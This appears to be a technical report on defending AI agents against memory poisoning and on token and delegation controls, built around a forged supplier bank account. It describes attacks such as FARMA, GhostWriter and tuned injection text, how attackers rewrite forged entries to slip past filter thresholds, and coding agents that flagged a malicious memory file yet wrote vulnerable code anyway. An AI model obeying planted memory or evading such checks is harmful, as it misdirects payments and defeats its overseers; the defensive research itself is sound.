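Automatic filters don't get tired, but they have to recognise a false record from its content or its source. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL to catch their own FARMA attack, in which forged log entries make a safety check look as if the agent has already done it. SENTINEL has five layers. Four are simple filters, which look for suspicious words and phrases and for untrustworthy sources. The other, called the Reasoning Guard, examines entries that resemble the agent's own decision records and scores them on five signals:

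- provenance anomaly, where an entry from an outside source reads like the agent's own log
- self-reference mismatch, where an entry cites more earlier cases than the memory contains
- suspicious pattern density, where an entry is full of stock phrases such as "established pattern"
- implausible claims, such as a perfect record over a large number of cases
- structure, where an entry opens the way forged ones typically do

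Each signal gives a score between 0 and 1, and the Guard combines them with equal weights:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

It rejects an entry if F is above 0.5, so at least three signals must fire.

Karamchandani and colleagues compared SENTINEL with a keyword filter and with A-MemGuard, which looks for records that differ from the majority. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully when its memory was empty but did what the attacker wanted when its memory contained the forged entries.

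| Agent | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (three models) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering (GPT-4o-mini) | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping (GPT-4o-mini) | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the differences between defences matter more now than the attack success rates. Almost all the protection came from the Reasoning Guard. On the hospital agent with GPT-4o-mini, removing the Guard raised the attack's success rate back to 100%, while removing any other layer made no difference.

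SENTINEL seems to interfere little with an agent's normal operation. It rejected none of 326 legitimate records, although with a sample of that size the true rejection rate could still be about 1%. Each check takes less than a millisecond and needs no extra model call.

But Karamchandani and colleagues took the list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the test mainly shows that SENTINEL recognises the attack it was built around. In a preliminary trial, they reworded the forged entries to avoid its patterns, and the Reasoning Guard no longer gave significant protection. They report no success rate for this version. Judging by the scoring, the rewording probably worked because an entry from FARMA's first phase sets off three signals, the minimum for rejection, so the attacker has to avoid only one.

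SENTINEL would also do little to protect the packaging supplier's record. "The supplier has a new account number" is a plain factual claim and doesn't resemble a decision log, so the Reasoning Guard would not examine it.

### GhostWriter and a language-model judge

The GhostWriter attack uses an email or calendar invitation to plant false facts of this kind, such as a new address for a colleague. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without a defence, the systems stored the false content in about 98% of attempts. Once retrieved, it changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

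Filters for prompt injection didn't help much. One, DataFilter, detected none of the attacks. A GPT model prompted to look for injections caught 85% of the attacks phrased as commands, but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests.

Torres and colleagues therefore propose AM-Sentry, which uses a language model to judge each record before the agent saves it. The most lenient of its three policies asks only whether the record is likely to be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties between 0 and 1, then calculates:

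usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry saves a record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1.0 for type and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for origin, so an instruction from such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8 and AM-Sentry rejects it. A supplier's bank details in the same email would probably count as contact information, which scores only 0.1 for type, so their vulnerability would be 0.08. If the model also judged the details essential, their usefulness would be at least 0.6 even with no trust in the sender, and AM-Sentry would save the false account number.

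Under the strictest policy, a model scores each record against a seven-item checklist, including whether the record could redirect communications or enable unauthorised actions, whether its source is trusted, and whether it contradicts existing memories. A bad score for potential harm leads to immediate rejection. A second model then looks for signs that injected text misled the first.

Torres and colleagues found that the middle policy still let in at least 70% of the false records with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini. The strictest policy let in 15% on average with the three larger models but 77% with Llama, which handled the checklist poorly. They then added a screen that checks records again when the agent retrieves them and drops any that contain untrusted instructions or contradict trusted information. With both controls, the attack changed the agent's behavior in fewer than 12% of cases on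 average with the larger models and in 20% with Llama.

The researchers measured the loss of usefulness by simulating a five-day working week and asking the agents to recall facts and carry out tasks. On one memory system, A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the score for matching a reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' choice of tools was mostly unaffected. The defence also needs up to two extra model calls for each write and further calls at retrieval.

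These results are encouraging, but the attackers in the test didn't know about AM-Sentry, and the researchers chose its weights by intuition. Better weights also wouldn't remove the difficulty of telling an attacker's email from a real supplier's. If the real supplier emails to say it has changed banks, its message, like the attacker's, comes from outside the firm, contradicts the stored record and redirects a payment. A policy strict enough to reject the attacker's email would probably reject the supplier's too, and the firm would go on paying a closed account.

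The security vendor Forcepoint has also proposed scoring memories for risk, but it has published no measurements, so nobody knows whether its version works better or worse. AM-Sentry's results show that scoring alone guarantees little. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, its middle and strictest policies produced very different results, although both score the same kinds of risk.

### Records that do harm only later

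Checking records before they are written to memory works best when the harm is visible in a single record. Gao and colleagues measured this on ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the MemPoison benchmark of July 2026, which has 1,227 cases. Some cases use one openly false record. Others split the deception between several plausible records, or use a record that matters only in a certain situation, such as preparing a month-end report.

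The table shows how often the agents' responses matched what the attacker wanted, averaged over the models. The last column shows how often the agents did the task correctly when nobody had planted a false record.

| Defence | One openly false record | Several combined records | Dormant record | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
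| Language-model judge before writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check prevented nearly nine in ten of the otherwise successful attacks that used one openly false record, but only a little over half of those that used several records, each of which can agree with everything the agent already knows. It prevented nearly two-thirds of those that used dormant records. Gao and colleagues conclude that defences that check records as they are written to memory have a structural blind spot. The consistency check's results fit that conclusion, but not all the other results do. The language-model judge prevented about three-quarters of otherwise successful attacks with dormant records, slightly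 more than with openly false ones, so a capable judge can apparently sometimes recognise a dormant record when it arrives.

Favouring reliable sources at retrieval helped mainly against combined records, probably because that attack fails if the agent doesn't retrieve all the pieces. Using this defence together with the consistency check and a filter for unusual records worked best overall, with almost no loss of accuracy.

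The perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, stopped few attacks and reduced the agents' ordinary accuracy by about a third. A version that Gao and colleagues adapted to the benchmark restored accuracy to 93.2% and cut the overall attack rate from 62.6% to 30.5%.

The consistency check would probably disrupt work in a real office more than the last column indicates. That column shows how well agents worked when no false record arrived, and it wasn't designed to measure how often the check would block a genuine change that contradicts an older record.

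### Labels that survive rewriting

A system can save a doubtful record with a provenance label and treat it cautiously later, instead of rejecting it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores four provenance fields with every memory: which agent created it, how it arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and a list of every later change. An investigator can use these fields to find everything a particular agent wrote. If an agent behaves well for a while and then starts adding contradictory content, its trust score falls. In the paper's test, the score fell by 72%.

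A label that names only the agent wouldn't catch the false bank details. The accounts-payable agent wrote that record itself, along with thousands of legitimate ones, so its trust score would be high. The label has to show that the information came from an email and which domain sent it. The software that receives the email should assign the label, so that the writer can't choose it. SENTINEL's source check gives FARMA's forged entries full trust because they name the agent as their source.

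Summarising and merging can then separate the information from its label. Suppose the memory system merges the attacker's note with a genuine one from the manager:

| Record | Label |
|---|---|
| "Packaging supplier has a new account number" | Outside email, unconfirmed |
| "Pay packaging supplier within 14 days" | Finance manager |
| "Pay packaging supplier within 14 days, to the new account" | ? |

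If the merged record keeps the manager's label, the account number appears to come from her. If it takes the less trusted label, the 14-day rule loses its authority as well. Using the less trusted label for every merged record would mark much of an agent's memory as untrusted, because much of what it learns involves emails and web pages. Keeping the two facts separate, each with its own label, is better, although it makes the memory larger and less tidy.

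False content can also lose its source label when an agent acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked false content through five memory systems over long series of tasks. After an agent retrieved a false memory and acted on it, the memory system would save an account of that session as a new record. With attack text tuned to each system, these later copies of the false content appeared in 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved any false content. The copies would look like the agent's own experience in a system that labels records by their immediate author.

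Even an accurate label is only more text for the model to consider. The label can prevent a payment only if software outside the model reads it and blocks the transaction.

### Separate users and separate files

MINJA, which attacks an agent by asking it ordinary questions, depends on users sharing one memory. Giving each user a separate memory prevents the attack, but the agent can no longer use what it learned from one colleague to help another. The storage software also has to support this separation. Munirathinam tested memorywire with five storage products and found that Letta and Cognee had no separate space for each user under a single agent, so filtering by user did not work in either.

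Some systems spread memory over several stores and combine the results, which helps if an attacker controls one of them. memorywire ignores the relevance scores that each store reports and uses only the order of the results. A record's combined score is the sum, over all the stores, of

1 / (60 + rank)

where the top result has rank 0. Two honest stores that put the right record first give it about 0.033, while a single dishonest store can give a false record at most 0.017. In Munirathinam's test with three stores, one of them dishonest, this method still returned every correct record. A method that trusted the highest reported score lost half of them, and 80% of its results came from the attacker. But memorywire normally writes each new record to every store. If the agent itself saves the false account number, all three stores will agree on it.

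Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep some of their memory in instruction files that they load at the start of a session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested these two products with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own files, although the researchers tried this only in an initial exploration. Harmful instructions that they planted directly in the files could influence both the current session and later ones. The success rate varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

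This resistance to overwriting may not stop a determined attacker, since MemGhost's specially trained emails usually succeeded where simple requests had failed. Many users also copy instruction files from strangers' public repositories, which can bypass the protection by accident.

A firm could make such files read-only for the agent and have a person review every change, as programmers do with code. The agent could then no longer update its own instructions from experience, which is much of the reason for having these files. Gadgil and colleagues call for defences that protect memory updates and still let the agent learn this way.

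### Attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and then fail once attackers study it, as SENTINEL and A-MemGuard did. FARMA repeats its entries to defeat A-MemGuard. On the hospital agent, A-MemGuard stopped none of the attacks, even in a more expensive version that used a language model as the judge. AM-Sentry and the defences in Gao and colleagues' benchmark were not tested against attacks redesigned to beat them.

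*MemoryDojo* shows how much an attacker can gain by adapting to a memory system, though it tests no defence. Yang and colleagues added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary tasks. In some runs, another model had first tuned the text by trial and error on synthetic tasks, using a description of the memory system.

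| Memory system | Later tasks affected, ordinary text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Tasks completed, ordinary text | Tasks completed, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 72.3% | 60.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 53.7% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

With ordinary text, Mem0 looks about as safe as Graphiti. With tuned text, attackers affected more than twice as many tasks on Mem0.

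Graphiti seems to resist attacks because of how it retrieves information. It stores whole episodes but returns only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, those statements left out the attacker's text. Retrieving information this way didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, but the agent may also miss legitimate details. After about 50 earlier conversations, an agent using Graphiti answered 70% of questions about them correctly, compared with 77% for one using A-MEM.

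That long history also weakened the attack, because false content had to compete with many genuine records. The share of later tasks affected fell to between zero and 5.3%. Even so, the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of the runs on Memora, and that figure matters more to an attacker who needs to misdirect only one payment.

Gadgil and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection got past them more than 90% of the time. Those defences protected single sessions rather than memory, but several memory filters may be vulnerable too because they rely on the same methods, such as keyword lists and language-model judges.

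### What a memory may authorise

An agent can recognise that a memory is malicious and still follow it. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave coding agents project files with instructions to remove security checks, presented either as good practice or as plain demands. The tests covered 36 programming tasks, using Claude Code on Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode on two other models. Some agents flagged the file as an attack and wrote vulnerable code anyway. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which is not part of the message the developer reads.

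The firm therefore shouldn't leave the decision to the model. The payment tool can accept a supplier's name and an amount, but no account number. The policy enforcement point then looks up the account in a list that only the finance manager can change. Bank details in the agent's memory may suggest that something has changed, but they can't redirect a payment.

On 24 March, the agent asks to pay the packaging supplier £7,400. Its memory contains the attacker's account number, but the money goes to the account on the list. If the agent reports that the two account numbers differ, the manager also learns about the false record. She has to check the record by phoning a number she already had, because the attacker could have supplied any phone number in the email or the agent's memory.

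The same approach works for other kinds of memory:

| What the agent remembers | What it may do | What the software relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has a new account | Ask the manager to confirm it | The list of confirmed accounts |
| The manager likes this supplier paid on arrival | Suggest paying early | The agreed payment terms |
| The manager approved the new account | Point her to the supposed approval | An approval in the firm's own records |
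| The agent checked the account last week | Mention the earlier check | A new check |

This defence adds work whenever a supplier's details really change. If the firm has 200 suppliers and each changes banks once every five years, the manager makes about 40 phone calls a year. That is little work for protecting every payment, and far less than reading every new memory would take. An invoice may also have to wait until she reaches the supplier.

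None of these studies tests such a rule, but the way the attack works suggests it would help, because the model would no longer choose the destination. FARMA's results also suggest that independent information helps. The attack always worked on the hospital agent, which could check only its own memory to see whether someone had validated the data. It worked about half the time on the question-answering and shopping agents, which could also see search results or product listings.

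The rule is much harder to apply to a general assistant. When a user asks which accountant to hire, no confirmed list contains the right answer, and a planted preference can affect the advice without authorising anything. For such uses, the firm still depends on filters, labels and the user's judgement. If somebody reads the reports, asking the agent to report what it saved also helps, as the MemGhost tests showed.

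### Removing a false record

Once the firm knows about the false account number, it has to find out how the number got into memory and what else came with it. memorywire keeps a journal of every write, with the identifier of the record it created, so an investigator can trace a false record to the call that wrote it. Here the journal would lead to the mailbox check on 3 March. The investigator could find the email itself only if the agent had noted which message it was reading. Anyone who can edit the journal file can also change its entries.

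Munirathinam tested recovery on PurgeBench, a benchmark that puts 30 false records of five kinds into a memory and then tries to clean it. The score rewards a procedure for removing false records, keeping useful ones and preventing the false ones from returning:

recovery = harmonic mean of (share removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to return

On Munirathinam's benchmark, doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. The best of seven procedures, deleting every record from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false records read like ordinary facts. Munirathinam built both the software and the benchmark, so these results need an independent check. They also depend on accurate source labels. In a firm that gets most of its supplier information by email, deleting everything from outside senders would remove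 many legitimate records too.

No automatic procedure removed false content embedded in an otherwise genuine record from a trusted source without also destroying useful information. For example, deleting the merged note about the packaging supplier would also delete the manager's 14-day rule. memorywire's recovery tool quarantines such records so that the agent can't retrieve them, and leaves the decision to a person. The manager would have to remove the account number and keep the rest. Until she did, the agent would have to work without the payment terms.

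Deleting the original record may not be enough either. In the *MemoryDojo* tests with tuned text, up to 18% of the sessions that retrieved false content retrieved only later copies. The firm also needs to search for records the agent wrote after using the false one, which is easier if each record lists the memories that influenced it.

An agent's report that it has removed a false memory shouldn't count as proof. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark with 310 cases, follows each false memory from the first write to the attempted repair. It then checks what remains in memory, including whether the harmless records survived, rather than relying on the agent's report.

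If the firm can't tell which records to trust, it can wipe the agent's memory and start again. It would be dangerous to let the agent do this itself, because an attacker might mislead it. *MutMem* (2026), which requires cryptographic authorisation for changes to memory, keeps its full deletion program offline and out of the agent's set of tools. A verified person has to type an exact confirmation before the program runs. The agent then loses everything it has learned, so the firm needs a separate copy of any essential records, starting with its suppliers' confirmed bank details.

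## Which defences protect an agent's credentials, and where do they stop?

Good credential defences can prevent most forgeries, make a copied token useless to a thief and limit a hijacked agent to a small task. They do little against false memories, because an agent acting on one misuses its own genuine token.

### Matching the defence to the failure

| What goes wrong | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
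|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals the signing key | Hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key, and regular replacement of keys | An intruder in the issuer's systems gets the hardware to sign a false token |
| A service accepts a token it should refuse | Checks on the signature, issuer, type of key, audience and expiry | One old interface skips a check |
| A thief copies a token | Sender-constrained tokens and short lifetimes | The thief also takes the agent's private key |
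| Someone reuses a token at another service | Audience limits | The other service ignores the audience |
| A grant outlives its purpose | Revocation | A service keeps accepting existing tokens until they expire |

Either of the first two defences would have stopped Storm-0558 from reading government email. Microsoft could have retired the 2016 key on schedule, or the mail system could have checked the type of key. Key protection would not have helped against the actor-token flaw in Entra ID, because the signature there was genuine.

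Token lifetime affects how quickly an issuer can retire a signing key. After the issuer starts signing with a new key, services must keep accepting the old one until the last genuine token signed with it expires. That takes an hour with one-hour tokens and 30 days with PraisonAI's default lifetime. The issuer can retire the old key sooner by making everyone log in again, and should do so if someone has stolen the key.

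Two standard methods make a token work only for its rightful holder. In DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is contacting. The service receiving the request accepts the token only if the statement is recent and the agent's public key matches the fingerprint. In mutual TLS, the agent proves that it has the private key for its certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the token.

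Sender-constrained tokens fail if the thief also gets the private key, or controls the agent's computer and can make it sign with that key. Drift kept its customers' tokens in its own cloud environment, and if it had stored private keys beside them, the attackers would probably have taken both. Sender-constrained tokens wouldn't have stopped EvilTokens either, because the victims approved the criminals' server and the issuer would have tied each token to the criminals' key.

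A thief who copies a token at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left to use it, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 15 days for a 30-day one. Thirty minutes is enough for an automated payment, and a thief with a stolen refresh token can keep getting new tokens until someone revokes the grant. A service that checks only the signature may still accept a token after the revocation. A bank could check the token with the issuer before every payment and rely on the signature alone for less serious requests, such as showing a balance.

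### A token that names both user and agent

The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, lets the agent swap the finance manager's token for one that names them both. The agent sends the issuer the manager's token and a second token that proves its own identity, and says which service it wants to use. The issuer checks both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token. In simplified form, it might contain:

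```
{
  "iss": "bank authorisation server",
  "sub": "finance manager",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable agent" },
  "aud": "bank payment service",
  "scope": "payments",
  "exp": "10:00 today"
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. If the agent hands the job to a sub-agent, the issuer can put the sub-agent in "act" and nest the first agent inside it, so the token records the whole chain. The bank can then log the manager and the agent separately, apply a lower limit to the agent, or block the agent without locking out the manager.

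The chain is mainly useful as a record. Under the standard, the bank should base its decision on the manager and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, points out that the standard leaves enforcement to implementers, and that the service must read nested claims to find the chain.

Naming the agent also doesn't reduce what it may do. The issuer can return a token with less authority than the one it received, but it doesn't have to. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares nine identity and delegation standards and rates token exchange as only partly ensuring that authority narrows at each step.

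### A chain that can only narrow

Suppose the accounts-payable agent creates a sub-agent to pay one invoice. The sub-agent needs far less authority than its parent:

| Holder | May do | Limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Anything the firm's bank account allows | The balance | As long as she has the job |
| Accounts-payable agent | Pay suppliers | £10,000 a payment | One hour |
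| Payment sub-agent | Pay the packaging supplier | £7,400, once | 10 minutes |

The rule for each step is

child's authority = parent's authority ∩ authority the parent passes on

where ∩ means whatever appears in both. If the agent tried to give its sub-agent a £50,000 limit, the sub-agent would still have only £10,000.

The issuer can enforce this by creating every new token itself. Another design, called a macaroon, lets each agent narrow its own token without contacting the issuer. It uses HMAC, the shared-secret signature, in a chain:

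s₀ = HMAC(issuer's secret, token number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "packaging supplier only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "no more than £7,400")

The accounts-payable agent gives its sub-agent the token number, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. To remove the £7,400 limit, the sub-agent would need s₁, which nobody can calculate from s₂. The sub-agent could add "no more than £50,000", but the £7,400 limit would still apply. The issuer knows the secret, so it can recalculate the chain and check the final value.

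This protects the firm only if the parent agent passes on the narrow token and withholds the broad one. Many agent programs give sub-agents everything the parent has, so a hijacked sub-agent doesn't need to break the chain. Someone also has to decide what access each task requires. If the token is too narrow, the sub-agent stops halfway through the job and requests more access.

### A broker that assumes the attacker controls the model

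Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for the security vendor VotalAI, assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They consider an agent system well governed only if such a model still can't exceed the authority that someone delegated to it. They test this against four threats:

- a confused deputy, tricked by injected text
- a thief who uses a stolen token from another computer
- privilege escalation, in which injected text gets an agent to request or use more authority than its task needs
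- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs

Dantuluri and Sundi applied these four threats to the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, and to the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The frameworks prevented none of the threats. The MCP rules partly prevented the use of stolen tokens, because each token should work at only one server, but did not prevent the other three threats. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of a model, but only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the text of the MCP rules. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the result shows what a firm has to add rather than a defect that the developers overlooked.

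To fill the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. At each handover between agents, it creates a short-lived token with narrower permissions and ties it to the receiving agent's identity. It checks every tool call without relying on the model. If someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects any token derived from it.

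The broker blocked all four threats and 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. This is some evidence against a careless mistake in how the broker reads tokens, but weak evidence about forgery in practice. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a signature anyway, and the test doesn't cover a stolen key like Storm-0558's because Dantuluri and Sundi assume that nobody compromises the broker.

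In one boundary test, an attacker who could present both the stolen token and the victim's identity got through, as expected. The protection against token theft is therefore only as reliable as the system that identifies each agent.

They also measured how many of the 8,100 possible actions in a synthetic environment a compromised sub-agent could take. Over 2,000 random scenarios, a sub-agent with its parent's bearer token could take all 8,100, while one using the broker could take 1.5 on average. Both numbers follow almost directly from the set-up, since the bearer token covered everything and the typical delegated task covered one or two actions. Under the broker, the number of actions a sub-agent can take depends on its task and doesn't grow as the company adds systems. A real company would get a smaller benefit if its tasks were broader, since a task like "Sort out the supplier accounts"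 might require hundreds of permissions.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so speed is not an obstacle. The main burden is running the broker and an identity system for every agent. Dantuluri and Sundi have not tested the broker with a live model, built it into the frameworks they examined, or released the code. VotalAI sells a product based on the same principles, which is another reason to want an independent test.

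### Tying a token to an agent's configuration

Agentic JWT is an attempt to include the user's intent in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common type of signed token. Goswami starts from the gap that OAuth leaves between what the user wanted and what the agent decides to do.

Before an agent can get tokens, the firm registers it with the issuer. A software library calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if the input changes. Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, a draft specification from June, defines it roughly as

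checksum = SHA-256(agent's name, prompt template, tools, model settings)

The firm can also register workflows, which are sequences of permitted steps. Whenever the agent needs a token, the library recalculates the checksum and sends it to the issuer along with the current workflow step. The issuer refuses the request if the checksum has changed, the agent is not allowed to perform that step, or a required earlier step is missing. Otherwise it issues a token, normally valid for five minutes, that contains the checksum, the workflow step and the agent's public key. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key.

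An attacker who secretly rewrote the accounts-payable agent's instructions would therefore change its checksum, and the agent would get no more tokens. The draft doesn't include memory in the calculation, so a false memory normally has no such effect:

| What the attacker changes | Does the checksum change? |
|---|---|
| The prompt template | Yes |
| The list of tools | Yes |
| A tool's code, but not its description | Only if the developer chose the optional stricter checksum |
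| The supplier's account number in memory | No, unless the developer puts memory in the prompt template |

If a developer included the memory in the checksum, the firm would have to register the accounts-payable agent again each time the agent saved a new record, which happens every day. The checksum would also show the issuer only that the memory had changed, not whether the new record was true.

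Goswami acknowledges a related problem with prompts. An agent adds the user's request and earlier tool results to its prompt template, and these legitimate changes are hard to distinguish from an injected instruction. He says his system handles this, but that he has not yet tested it across a range of real situations.

The protocol also records intent in little detail. A token might show that the agent is at the "make payment" step of the "pay matched invoices" workflow, but the fraudulent payment of 24 March is at the same step. The firm could require the manager's approval at an earlier step, and the issuer would then refuse a payment token until the list of completed steps included that approval. But the library on the firm's computer supplies the list, so an attacker who tampered with the library could report an approval that never happened. The library also sends a checksum of itself,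 but an altered copy could send the expected value. Goswami offers hardware-based verification as an option for firms that need more assurance.

He reports that a prototype blocked every threat he reproduced in a system of four agents that repair vulnerable software. He left the full results to a later paper, so readers have little evidence to judge the claim by. He has applied for a patent on the design. The specification is a draft that anyone may revise or ignore, and it would help only if issuers, agent developers and services all adopted it.

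### The MCP rules and what servers do

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a client in the agent's software connects to a server that provides the tools. MCP's current rules on tokens are in *Authorization*, dated 28 July 2026.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Whether to control access | Optional |
| Audience | The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must refuse tokens issued for any other |
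| Other services' tokens | The server must neither accept them nor pass them on |
| Form of token | The client sends a bearer token with every request, and never in the web address |
| New clients | Clients may still register themselves with the issuer, but the rules now discourage this |

The audience rules are the strongest part, since they limit the damage if one tool leaks a token. The July edition also protects against dishonest issuers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must now check the issuer's name in any login response that includes one. A client may not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another.

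The rules protect less well against theft, because they call for bearer tokens. They also let an agent's permissions grow, unlike a chain that can only narrow them. When a server asks for an extra permission, the client should normally request it along with all its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access in the middle of a job. An agent that runs for weeks could end up with a very broad token this way.

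In the spring of 2026, practice was well behind the rules. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one MCP's opening message, and identified 7,973 live servers.

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
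| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.0% |

Authorisation is optional, so a server without access control doesn't break the rules. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one was meant for internal use, and its owner had forgotten to restrict it, so anyone could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers.

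The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, let a stranger register a program and have login codes sent to any web address. The attacker registers his own address and sends the victim a link to the real login page. When the victim logs in and approves the request, the issuer sends a one-time code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

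In 81 servers, the issuer didn't require PKCE, a safeguard in which the client creates a secret at the start of the login and must show it to redeem the code. PKCE stops an attacker from redeeming a code intercepted from another program. It wouldn't stop the registration attack, because the attacker starts that login himself and knows the secret. Sender-constrained tokens wouldn't help either, since the issuer would tie the token to the attacker's key. The issuer has to restrict where it sends codes and show the user the destination before she approves. In 72 servers, the approval page didn't show the destination.

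Zhou and colleagues arrived at the 119 servers by keeping only those that let clients register themselves, because the others needed manual set-up, and then removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test. Flaws in self-registration are therefore probably less common among OAuth servers in general. The researchers didn't test whether servers follow the most important MCP rule, which is to reject tokens meant for other services, so there is no measurement of how many do.

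The study appeared in May, two months before the current rules, and some servers may have improved since, but earlier guidance did not solve the problem. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes flaws in remote MCP servers that let an attacker take over a user's account with a malicious link. The company reported them in July and August 2025, vendors fixed their servers in September, and the protocol's maintainers added explicit guidance in November. Zhou and colleagues still found seven servers that would forward a login code to an attacker's address if the attacker altered part of the login link.

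### A genuine token and the wrong account

Suppose the firm and its bank adopt all these defences. On 24 March, the agent asks to pay the packaging supplier's invoice, with the attacker's account number in its memory:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature | The real issuer signed the token |
| Proof of possession | The request came with the agent's own key |
| Audience and expiry | The token is for this bank and still valid |
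| Delegation | The manager authorised the agent to pay suppliers |
| Configuration | The agent's prompt and tools have not changed |
| Amount | £7,400 is below the £10,000 limit |

The bank pays the attacker. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker would also allow the payment if the agent's task was to pay suppliers, because the broker limits a hijacked agent to its delegated authority but doesn't check how the agent uses that authority.

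The firm could narrow the token further, to allow only one payment of £7,400 to one account. This prevents the fraud if the issuer takes the account number from the manager's list of confirmed accounts. But if the agent supplies the number when requesting the token, the issuer will sign the attacker's number, and the bank will receive a genuine token for the fraudulent payment.

Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, a system that works out from the user's request what each action should contain, so that a service can check that a value came from the request and not from injected text. That would suit a request such as "pay £7,400 to this account". But the accounts-payable agent has only a standing instruction to pay invoices that match an order. That instruction doesn't include the account number, so PAuth would need another trustworthy source for it.

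A policy enforcement point can reduce the loss even when it can't recognise the fraud. But an attacker who can't take £50,000 in one payment might take it in seven payments of £7,400, each within the firm's limit. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. A daily cap on payments is easy to write, but a cap high enough for the firm's busiest day leaves plenty of room for theft on a quiet one. Rules are much harder to write for harm that is difficult to count, such as when an agent discloses one harmless fact to each of 20 people, who then combine what they were told.

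If the agent paid only the accounts on the manager's confirmed list, the attacker would not get the £7,400, but the agent could still make payments she didn't want. Suppose half the boxes arrived damaged and she told the supplier by telephone that the firm wouldn't pay. The invoice would still match the order and the account number would be correct, so the agent would pay unless she had recorded the dispute somewhere the software could check.
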